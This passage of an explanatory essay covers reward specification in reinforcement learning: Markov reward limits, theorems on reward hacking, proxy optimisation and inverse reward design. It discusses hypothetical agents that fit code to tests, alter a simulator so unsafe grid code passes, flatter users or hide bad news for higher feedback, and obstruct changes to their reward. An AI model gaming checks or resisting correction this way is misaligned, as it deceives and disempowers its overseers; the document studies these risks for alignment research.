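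People can reasonably dispute these conditions. Completeness, for instance, rules out having no preference between two things, which is different from valuing them equally. Some philosophers think virtues such as justice and mercy are incomparable in this way.

If preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function u that gives each history a number and whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. A designer could then reward each step by how much it raises u. But calculating that amount may require remembering the entire history, and reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action.

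Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. Together, the five conditions hold exactly when utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t is the first step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. For any two continuations A and B, subtracting one such equation from the other gives

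$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

The first step can therefore shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but never reverse it. Ordinary preferences often break this rule. Someone may prefer pizza to curry for dinner, but prefer curry if they had pizza for lunch.

The theorem settles the hypothesis by identifying which preferences a Markov reward can represent, but it doesn't make the reward easy to find. The designer must already have consistent preferences over every possible history, including ones nobody has imagined. Individual reward values also mean nothing on their own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask what a reward of "7" could mean, and answer that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they express.

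### A task that needs memory

Abel and colleagues give an example of a task that no Markov reward can express, even though it has only two states and two actions. In a simplified version, an agent visits a left room and then a right room, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The designer wants it to press a different button in each room and doesn't care which one it presses first.

Suppose in the left room button 1 earns a and button 2 earns b, while in the right room button 1 earns c and button 2 earns d. The last column of the table shows what happens when the agent also has a memory.

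| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Return without memory | Return with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | a + c | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | a + d | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | b + c | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | No | b + d | 0 |

1-then-2 beats 1-then-1 only if d is greater than c, and 2-then-1 beats 2-then-2 only if c is greater than d. No choice of numbers satisfies both requirements, because the value of a button in the right room depends on what the agent did in the left one.

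A designer might choose one of the acceptable policies and reward that. Awarding one point for button 1 on the left and one point for button 2 on the right makes 1-then-2 the best policy, with a return of 2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that this always works for a single policy that takes a fixed action in each state. They still think designers should care about the whole ranking of policies, because training in complex environments seldom finds the best one. In the two rooms, this reward gives 2-then-1, which is also acceptable, a return of 0, below both of the unacceptable policies. An agent that had learned 2-then-1 would therefore get a higher return by switching to an unacceptable policy.

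Adding memory to the state fixes the problem completely. If the state in the right room includes which button the agent pressed earlier, the designer can give one point for pressing the other button and nothing otherwise. The two acceptable policies then earn 1 and all others earn 0. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding to the state resolves the original example, and *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that does this kind of conversion automatically.

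Some tasks need much more memory than others. To reward a robot for always moving in the same direction, another task that a Markov reward can't express without added memory, the state only needs to include the first direction it took. A reward that depends on the exact order of 20 button presses may have to distinguish more than a million histories. Language models largely avoid this problem because their state already includes all the text of the attempt so far. A checker that reads the finished answer can reward any pattern in it.

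Tasks of this kind are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested whether any Markov reward could make exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting, no such reward existed for some of the sets, and these sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, so a designer with a small enough problem can check in advance whether the state needs more memory.

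### Risk and competing objectives

Adding memory to the state also helps when a designer wants to avoid risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the gamble, which averages 5.5. A cautious designer might instead want to maximise the expected square root of the total, which is about 2.24 for the safe policy and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward on the original states cannot generally express this kind of objective. But if the state includes the running total, the designer can reward each increase in its square root, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

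Conflicting objectives are a harder problem. Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and Skalse and Abate prove that weighted sums are essentially the only combinations of several rewards it can represent. A weighted sum allows enough success on one objective to make up for any failure on another. Except in special cases, it cannot express a rule such as "judge each policy by its worst result on any objective".

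Limits on averages have the same difficulty. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible while keeping expected energy use at or below 10 units a day. Plan A gives 3 trips for 8 units, and plan B gives 6 trips for 14 units, so the company must choose A. If a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi follows the plan or stays in the garage, where it uses 2 units, plan A averages 1.5 trips and 5 units, while plan B averages 3 trips and 8 units. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B.

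Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity. Remembering what happened during the day cannot fix this, because the limit depends on the average over everything that might have happened. A limit on each day's actual energy use would be easier to handle, since the reward could include a penalty whenever the taxi exceeds it.

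Some instructions concern possibilities even more directly. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. Whether the agent obeys depends on whether it could go back, even if it never tries. They prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express tasks of this type either.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, disputes their view that a single reward is the more general approach. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a narrower objection based on biology. It accepts that one number can combine several drives, but argues that drives with minimum thresholds are hard to combine this way.

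The premise is therefore false as a claim about every goal that people can coherently express, but it holds for a very large class of them, especially when the state includes enough memory. For a task like proving a theorem or fixing a bug, a single number can usually represent the designer's preferences, and the much more common difficulty is that nobody can compute it.

### Goals without an obvious check

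Critics can point out that a program can check a Lean proof but can't confirm that an agent has provided most of what people want, such as good advice, a fair workplace or a happier life. Supporters have a stronger reply than waiting for better tests.

Part of their answer is that people can recognise many things they cannot define. Silver and colleagues therefore count human feedback, such as ratings, surveys and comments, among the possible rewards for "I'll know it when I see it" goals. Silver and Sutton add that the world contains many measurable signals, including costs, error rates, exam results, sales, energy consumption and reported pain. A designer may be able to approximate a vague goal by combining several of them.

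They also propose letting users adjust the combination as they go. A user might ask an assistant to "improve my fitness". A neural network turns this request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the agent learns to increase that reward. If the user later reports being exhausted, the network changes the reward, perhaps by giving more weight to sleep. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, which one can write as

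$$\max_w \; F(\pi_w), \qquad \text{where } \pi_w \text{ maximises } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_w(x_t)\Big]$$

Here x_t stands for the measured signals at time t, w for the adjustable settings of the reward network, π_w for the policy produced by training on that reward, and F for the user's feedback. The inner level can use an enormous number of automatic measurements, while the outer level needs only occasional comments from a person, so a small amount of human data could direct a lot of autonomous learning.

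This proposal is attractive because nobody has to write the perfect reward at the start. Silver and Sutton apply it to the thought experiment of an AI system that turns the world into paperclips. In their version, people show concern as the paperclips pile up, and the system modifies its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how organisations change a target after noticing that employees are gaming it.

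But the proposal is only a sketch. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal website, asks which observations should become rewards, how their meaning should change with context and which should take priority when two of them conflict. These are mostly the original questions of reward specification, which the proposal leaves to a neural network. A grounded signal can also be the wrong one to optimize. A drug that slows the heart would improve the assistant's heart-rate figures without making the user any fitter.

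The user's feedback is also a proxy reward. Silver and Sutton accept that it can be regarded as the agent's overall objective, and the measured signals as a means of increasing it. An agent could then gain by flattering the user, hiding bad news or lowering the user's expectations. User feedback also doesn't necessarily reflect the interests of anyone else. For example, a company that asks for higher sales may be pleased with an agent that misleads its customers.

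The answer about paperclips also works only if people notice the problem in time, understand its cause and can still change the reward. That is plausible for a fitness assistant whose user feels tired after a week, but much less so when the harm is hidden, slow to appear or irreversible. Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that correcting rewards by trial and error offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

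## The view that no fixed reward survives unlimited optimisation

Silver and Sutton's answer to the paperclip story depends on people changing the reward in time. Other researchers have tried to prove that no reward fixed in advance would have been good enough. They argue that even a carefully designed proxy differs somewhere from the intended reward, and that an agent that optimises hard enough will find the places where the difference matters.

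Three theorems make up most of the mathematical case. The harm they predict ranges from a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order to a catastrophe, and predictions of greater harm need stronger assumptions.

### Rankings that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Take two rewards, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under each. The rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

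$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. For example, when the coding agent from the opening section switches from genuine repairs to code fitted to the tests, the proxy return rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the intended return falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

Two kinds of proxy are always safe by this definition, but neither helps the designer much. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so an agent learns nothing from it. An equivalent reward ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, which is what the designer couldn't write down. A useful simplification would ignore some of the distinctions in the intended reward without reversing any.

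Such simplifications exist when an agent has only a few options. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, because a clean kitchen can at most make up for one of the other rooms. But if the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean.

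Whether a reward can safely ignore finer differences also depends on the exact values involved. A reward that counts clean rooms is safe for an owner who values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe examples stop being safe if the agent can make choices at random. Under the reward that ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the attic scores 1. Cleaning the kitchen and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic scores only 0.5 on average, but it gives the owner an average of 1.5 clean rooms instead of 1.

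The coding agent example shows how the general proof works. Suppose the designer improves the tests so that fitted code passes only 30% of the time. The agent can also submit nothing, which never passes or fixes anything.

| Policy | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always fit the code to the tests | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Always submit nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Repair one time in three, otherwise submit nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |

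Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. The fourth scores lower than fitted code on the proxy but higher on the intended reward, so the pair of rewards is still hackable.

Such a mixture has a repair rate between the two rates that match fitted code on each reward. An agent that repairs one bug in six and otherwise submits nothing does as well as fitted code on the intended reward, but it would have to repair one in two to match fitted code on the proxy. At any rate in between, such as one in three, it beats fitted code on the intended reward and loses to it on the proxy. No such rate exists only if the two rewards give the same matching rate for every policy, in which case they rank all policies identically.

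This proof lets the agent toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues prove the same thing for policies that look only at the current state, using the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more visual proof. It treats every policy as a point on a map, where each of the two rewards has an uphill direction at each point. If the two directions differ at some point, a small step from there can go uphill on one reward and downhill on the other. Otherwise, the rewards rank all policies alike.

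The theorem covers any set of policies that contains at least one policy together with all slight variations on it. Within such a set, only trivial and equivalent pairs are unhackable. The result also holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum and for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, because each still contains a policy together with all slight variations on it.

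For almost any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the intended reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in the proof. The claim fails if the policies all lie on one straight line when plotted by how often they take each action, since a reward can only rise, fall or stay level along a line. The result guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists. To recognise it, a designer would generally have to know the intended ranking of the policies already.

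### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy that ranks two policies in the wrong order might do almost no harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much a designer can lose when the proxy includes only some of the things that matter. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the intended reward, which they call utility, rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so an agent eventually can't increase one without reducing another.

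In their example, a system recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

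| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Someone who tested the system only up to the middle row would conclude that the proxy works well.

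Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The harm depends on how low the minimum is. In the table it is zero, so the final loss is modest.

The loss can also be unlimited. Suppose the sum of a measured attribute x and an omitted attribute y cannot exceed zero, and utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. When both are zero, utility is −2. When x is 10 and y is −10, it is about −1,024. Raising x from 9 to 10 adds only about a thousandth to utility, while lowering y from −9 to −10 subtracts 512.

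The general theorem requires that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If that holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states with utility above that level. From there, the agent can always raise the proxy further by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state above the level, so its utility must be below the level.

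In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer complained that the paper's result follows mostly from its assumptions. The paper assumes that more of every attribute is always better and that every attribute uses up resources, so it is hardly surprising that an agent sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. In reality, improving one attribute sometimes improves another.

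*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees to study agents that partly share the designer's aims. In a simple version, an agent divides 100 hours between two equally important qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the evaluation and the designer's real aims influence the agent equally, it spends 80 hours on the measured quality and 20 on the other, although 50 hours on each would be best. The distortion is unavoidable in this model, but total quality falls by only about 5%, from 14.1 to 13.4.

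Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools and all their pairs make 55 things to evaluate, and a hundred tools make 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91% of these with ten tools but only 10% with a hundred. This assumes that each interaction is a separate quality that matters. Wang and Huang accept, however, that work on a measured quality often improves unmeasured ones, and that formal verification can sometimes cover everything.

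Their claim that one overall score controls only one quality, however sophisticated the evaluator, is less convincing. The designer's objective in their own model is a single number, so an evaluator that reported it accurately would cause no distortion. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also states that a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task needs.

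### How many bits a safe reward needs

If every practical proxy is imperfect, a designer will want to know how good a proxy must be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) expresses the answer in bits of information about the designer's wishes.

Their theorem concerns what they call consequentialist rewards, meaning those that depend only on outcomes. An outcome is the whole course of events that follows. For a coding agent, this could be every request, test log and piece of data it will ever encounter. Many of Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards are consequentialist in this sense.

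Catastrophe is defined here by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy is one chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The best expected result of any such policy is called the contemporary value, because it is close to how things are before anyone deploys the agent.

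An uninformed reward is chosen with the same lack of knowledge. An example is an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. If a very capable robot maximised those scores, it would rearrange the world to fit an arbitrary pattern, largely regardless of what people need. The primordial value is the best expected result of maximising such a reward, and the theorem mainly concerns cases where this value is close to zero. A catastrophe is an expected result below some threshold between these two values.

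In a less fanciful case, they describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Doing nothing leaves the grid as it is, and random changes to the code would probably never get past review. Suppose the agent is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a much larger blackout.

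The theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

Here v is the safety threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about once it knew its environment.

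The proof is easiest to follow in a toy version, where q is the share of outcomes that are safe. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes are split at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. Any particular outcome then has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy has to score a safe outcome highest in nearly every group.

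Picking out one item in a thousand takes about 10 bits. If the designer accepts being right 90% of the time, each group requires at least about 8.5 bits, so a million groups require at least 8.5 million. The reward has to specify what the agent should do in each world it might encounter.

For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of them. No designer could supply that much information, but the toy example needs only about one megabyte. The theorem establishes how the amount required depends on p, q and v, but that amount also depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how unpredictable the attainable ones are, and nobody has measured either.

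### Why weaker optimisation can help

The same paper includes a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit improves on the contemporary value if the agent optimises it gently enough.

The agent starts with a probability distribution over uninformed policies and shifts probability towards those with higher proxy returns, with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting distribution. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × proxy return), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here λ is the optimisation pressure, and when it is zero the distribution stays the same.

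Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the starting policies are helpful, with a proxy return of 1 and an intended return of 0.5. One in 10,000 is disastrous, with a proxy return of 2 and an intended return of −1. The rest do nothing and score 0 on both.

| Pressure λ | Share of disastrous policies | Average proxy return | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
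| 4 | 4.5% | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 28% | 1.27 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 75% | 1.75 | −0.62 |

At first, the agent mostly replaces useless policies with helpful ones, because disastrous policies are rare. Under more optimisation pressure, it starts to select disastrous policies because their higher proxy scores outweigh their rarity.

For the general proof, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. The noise favours no policy on average, so the first slight increase in optimisation pressure is beneficial as long as some starting policies are better than others. The result guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a given designer's proxy may not be suitable. It also doesn't establish where the designer should stop optimising, and the proxy column in the table doesn't show when the intended return starts to fall.

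Limiting how far ahead an agent plans can also help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* deals with agents whose reward is correct but whose predictions are slightly wrong. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each prediction puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next states. The paper's bound then rules out reversals of more than one point in the ranking of policies if the effective planning horizon is at most 11 steps. Making the predictions a hundred times more accurate extends this limit only to 101 steps.

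### What training would have to do

The hackability theorem is a worst-case result. It implies that, unless a proxy is trivial or equivalent to the intended reward, a designer cannot rule out policy changes that raise the proxy reward but lower the intended one just by studying the two rewards. It doesn't establish whether such a change will occur in training, how soon, or how much harm would follow. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that people had usually avoided hacking in practice up to then.

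The definition of hackability even counts reversals that nobody would worry about. A robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly on a dishwashing reward and well on the intended one. This makes the two rewards a hackable pair, though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across such a policy.

The direction of training matters as well. For a small update, the change in the intended return is roughly

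$$\Delta J_{\text{intended}} \approx \eta \; \nabla J_{\text{proxy}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{intended}}$$

where η is the step size and the two gradients are the uphill directions of the two rewards. The product is positive whenever those directions are less than 90 degrees apart. By the strict definition, a difference of one degree is enough to make the rewards hackable, yet at one degree nearly all of each training step still helps. The danger is that the angle may widen as the agent improves. In the recommender example, the benefit of a further step towards higher proxy scores shrinks to nothing at the middle row and is negative after it.

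Real training also doesn't search every policy. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible texts, so the model can't represent every slight variation of a policy, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets of policies like this sometimes allow safe simplifications and sometimes don't. But the argument about uphill directions also applies to the model's parameters. If the proxy and the intended reward have different uphill directions there, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy and lowers the intended reward.

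The two stronger theorems assume much more about the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent eventually reaches the highest possible proxy score, or raises the score without limit. Marklund and colleagues' agent, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, knows its environment and picks the best policy for its reward. The Alignment Newsletter, discussing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, expresses doubt that maximising expected utility is a good model of the AI systems that developers build by default. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, which no longer explicitly optimises anything when people use it. They leave to later work the question of whether such a model might still behave like an optimiser.

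Some researchers prefer a definition closer to what designers fear. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates one from Laidlaw and colleagues, which first requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is then hackable only if fully optimising it gives a worse true return than the reference policy does. By this standard, the one-degree difference may not matter. Fitted code fails the standard if the reference policy makes genuine repairs, because the true return falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

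### What a learned reward already contains

The bit-counting theorem assumes that outcomes have independent rewards, so learning that one future is terrible gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single line in a log file. Human preferences, however, are strongly correlated across outcomes. Somebody who objects to a blackout on Monday also objects to one on Tuesday, so one statement about blackouts covers an enormous number of outcomes.

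Marklund and colleagues deal with this by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and different cells are independent. The theorem then applies to cells instead of single outcomes. If each cell in the toy example contains 1,000 outcomes, the chance that an agent can attain at least one outcome in a given cell is about one in 1,000, and the requirement falls from 8.5 million bits to about 8,500.

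They argue that generalisation probably won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If either everything in a cell is attainable or nothing is, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. This assumption is plausible for small cells but not for broad ones. An agent may be very unlikely to produce one exact sequence of log entries, but it has many ways to keep the lights on. How broadly a reward generalises could therefore change the answer by many orders of magnitude.

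Learned rewards also start with far more information than an untrained network. A reward model for language usually begins as a language model trained on a great deal of writing about what people like, fear and forbid. Whatever it retains from this text counts towards the required bits, as do the ratings that developers collect afterwards. The total may still be too small, but the comparison with an arbitrary reward, which makes the theorem alarming, describes current reward models poorly.

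Even so, a reward can be almost entirely right and still mislead an agent badly. In their earlier work on means and ends, Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with a large reward M for reaching a final goal, after which the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is exact except that it also gives M/20 per step at a stepping stone on the way. If a full round takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal yields about M/100 per step. Waiting at the stepping stone yields five times as much, so the best policy under the proxy stays there. The theorem shows that a reward needs enough bits to be safe, but having enough doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones.

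### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

A designer might try to avoid the catastrophe theorem by scoring the agent's actions and ignoring their consequences. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological and give the example of training a system to imitate human actions. A system that copies grid engineers has no incentive to look for strange ways of reducing outages, but it is also unlikely to discover methods that no engineer knows. Rewarding outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

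The hackability theorem also applies to rewards that score actions, because the rewards it covers can depend on both the situation and the action. If a reviewer approves or rejects each of a coding agent's edits, the total approval is still a proxy, and it is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the intended reward does.

This danger probably depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that chooses each edit only for the approval that edit will receive gains nothing from a long-term plan. An agent that maximises its total future approval might gain by winning the reviewer's trust and then exploiting it. Although this second agent is nominally rewarded for its actions, it is again pursuing an outcome.

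### Changing the reward during use

All three theorems concern a fixed reward, and changing the reward can change the result completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest rewarding whichever attributes currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommender example, these are always the scarcest attributes. Revenue and engagement are the right targets at the start, but at the middle row all four attributes are equally valuable. A designer who checks at that point can switch the system off at the maximum utility of 20.

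They prove that small steps of this kind always increase utility if the agent does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can respond. Without the first condition, an agent might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. People must also remain able to change the reward, and an agent could have reasons to obstruct this.

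Another option is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this can produce odd behaviour in a changing world. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the agent has to keep cutting the tree back. The same reviewer objected that choosing the most valuable attributes requires knowing the true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could use it as the reward.

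The objection is right about the proof but probably too strong in practice. People often notice that a community has become unpleasant without being able to write a formula for well-being. Marklund and colleagues also regard continual updating as promising, since a designer can comment on behaviour as it happens and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its theorem's conditions, optimising a repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. This rules out hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, but not every reversal in the ranking.

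*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a cycle in which a policy exploits the evaluator, people repair the evaluator, and the policy adapts to the repair under further optimisation. The reward stays fixed between repairs, so how quickly the agent learns to exploit it matters as much as the quality of the repairs.

The theorems therefore still apply to Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward unless people can also correct the user feedback that guides it, because feedback that cannot be corrected is itself a fixed reward.

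## The view that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants

All three theorems assume an agent that maximises a reward exactly as written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues question that assumption in their 2017 work on inverse reward design. They argue that the agent should treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and as weak evidence outside the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. The agent can then act cautiously where that evidence is weak.

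They compare this with ordinary conversation. Someone told that some of the apples are red usually concludes that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. An agent can reason the same way about a reward, by considering what the designer would have written if they had wanted something different.

### Working backwards from a proxy

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by the intended reward:

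$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here r̃ is the proxy, r* is the intended reward and ξ is what an agent following the proxy does in training. β measures the designer's skill. When β is zero, the designer picks a proxy at random, and when it is very large, the designer nearly always picks the best one available. By Bayes' rule, a candidate for the intended reward becomes more probable if a designer who wanted it would probably have written this proxy.

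Suppose a robot can cross a field by a dirt path of six squares or a grass shortcut of three. The designer's written reward deducts 1 point for each dirt square and 3 for each grass square. It also deducts 1 point for each square of any other surface, because the designer never thought of lava. For simplicity, assume the only other proxy the designer could have chosen deducts 1 point for grass as well, which would have sent the robot over the grass. The robot starts with four equally likely candidates for what the designer wants, and β is 1.

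| Intended cost of grass | Intended cost of lava | Intended return, dirt path | Intended return, grass shortcut | Chance of writing this proxy | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −6 | −9 | 95% | 48% |
| 3 | 100 | −6 | −9 | 95% | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | −6 | −3 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | −6 | −3 | 5% | 2% |

The robot is now about 95% sure that the designer wants it to avoid grass. It still gives lava an even chance of being disastrous, because nothing that happened in training depended on how bad lava is.

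Now the robot reaches a new field. One route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, and the other is a detour of ten dirt squares. The proxy gives the lava route −4 and the detour −10, so a robot that takes the proxy literally drives into the lava. A cautious robot compares each route's worst score under its candidate rewards, −202 for the lava route and −10 for the detour, and takes the detour.

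Inferring a range of possible rewards does not by itself make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over all candidate rewards is the same as maximising a single reward, their mean, which discards the uncertainty. If the robot had started with only a 1% probability that lava is disastrous, the mean penalty for a lava square would be about 2 points. The lava route would then have a total penalty of about 6, and a robot that averages would take it, while one that plans for the worst case would still go around.

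Comparing worst cases also requires a common reference point. Adding 1,000 points to every route under one candidate doesn't change which route scores highest under that candidate, but it can change which candidate gives a route its lowest score. In the example, the penalty for dirt is the same under every candidate, so the comparison is fair. Of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the best set the score of typical training behaviour to zero under every candidate.

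### Lavaland and later work

The original experiments took place in a small grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map also had about 5% lava, and the researchers counted how often the robot entered the lava. In the easier version, the robot had a sensor reading for lava, but the proxy's weight on that reading was arbitrary. In a harder version, it had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. Robots that inferred a distribution and planned for the worst case avoided lava far better than those that followed the proxy literally. Every method did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

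Another version was modelled on the boat race, where points and progress had seemed to rise together. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. A proxy based on either sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, so the cautious robot relied on neither alone and went to a target that both sensors identified.

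These results come from toy worlds, and the researchers acknowledged the method's limits. A robot that avoids anything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs something close to the intended reward among its candidates. If the candidates in the example had not included a penalty of 100 for lava, the robot would have driven in with complete confidence. The model of the designer allows for random errors but not for systematic ones, such as always forgetting the same kind of hazard.

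A later paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), gets more evidence from designers by letting them write a separate proxy for each training environment, then combining the proxies into one distribution. In the example, the designer might write a second proxy, for the field with lava, that sends the robot on the detour. A designer who thought lava harmless would have had only about a 0.25% chance of writing that proxy, so the probability that lava is disastrous rises from 50% to over 99%. The method helps here only if somebody thinks to include lava in a training environment.

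*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the intended reward to take forms other than the simple weighted sum of features used in Lavaland, as long as the agent can compute probabilities over the candidate rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes caution as preferring actions whose reward varies little between candidates.

### A reward that only the person knows

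Writing a reward function is only one of the things people do that reveal what they want. They also give instructions, make corrections and get on with their own work. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a more general framework, now usually called an assistance game. A person and an agent act in the same world and share the reward

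$$R(s, a_H, a_R;\, \theta)$$

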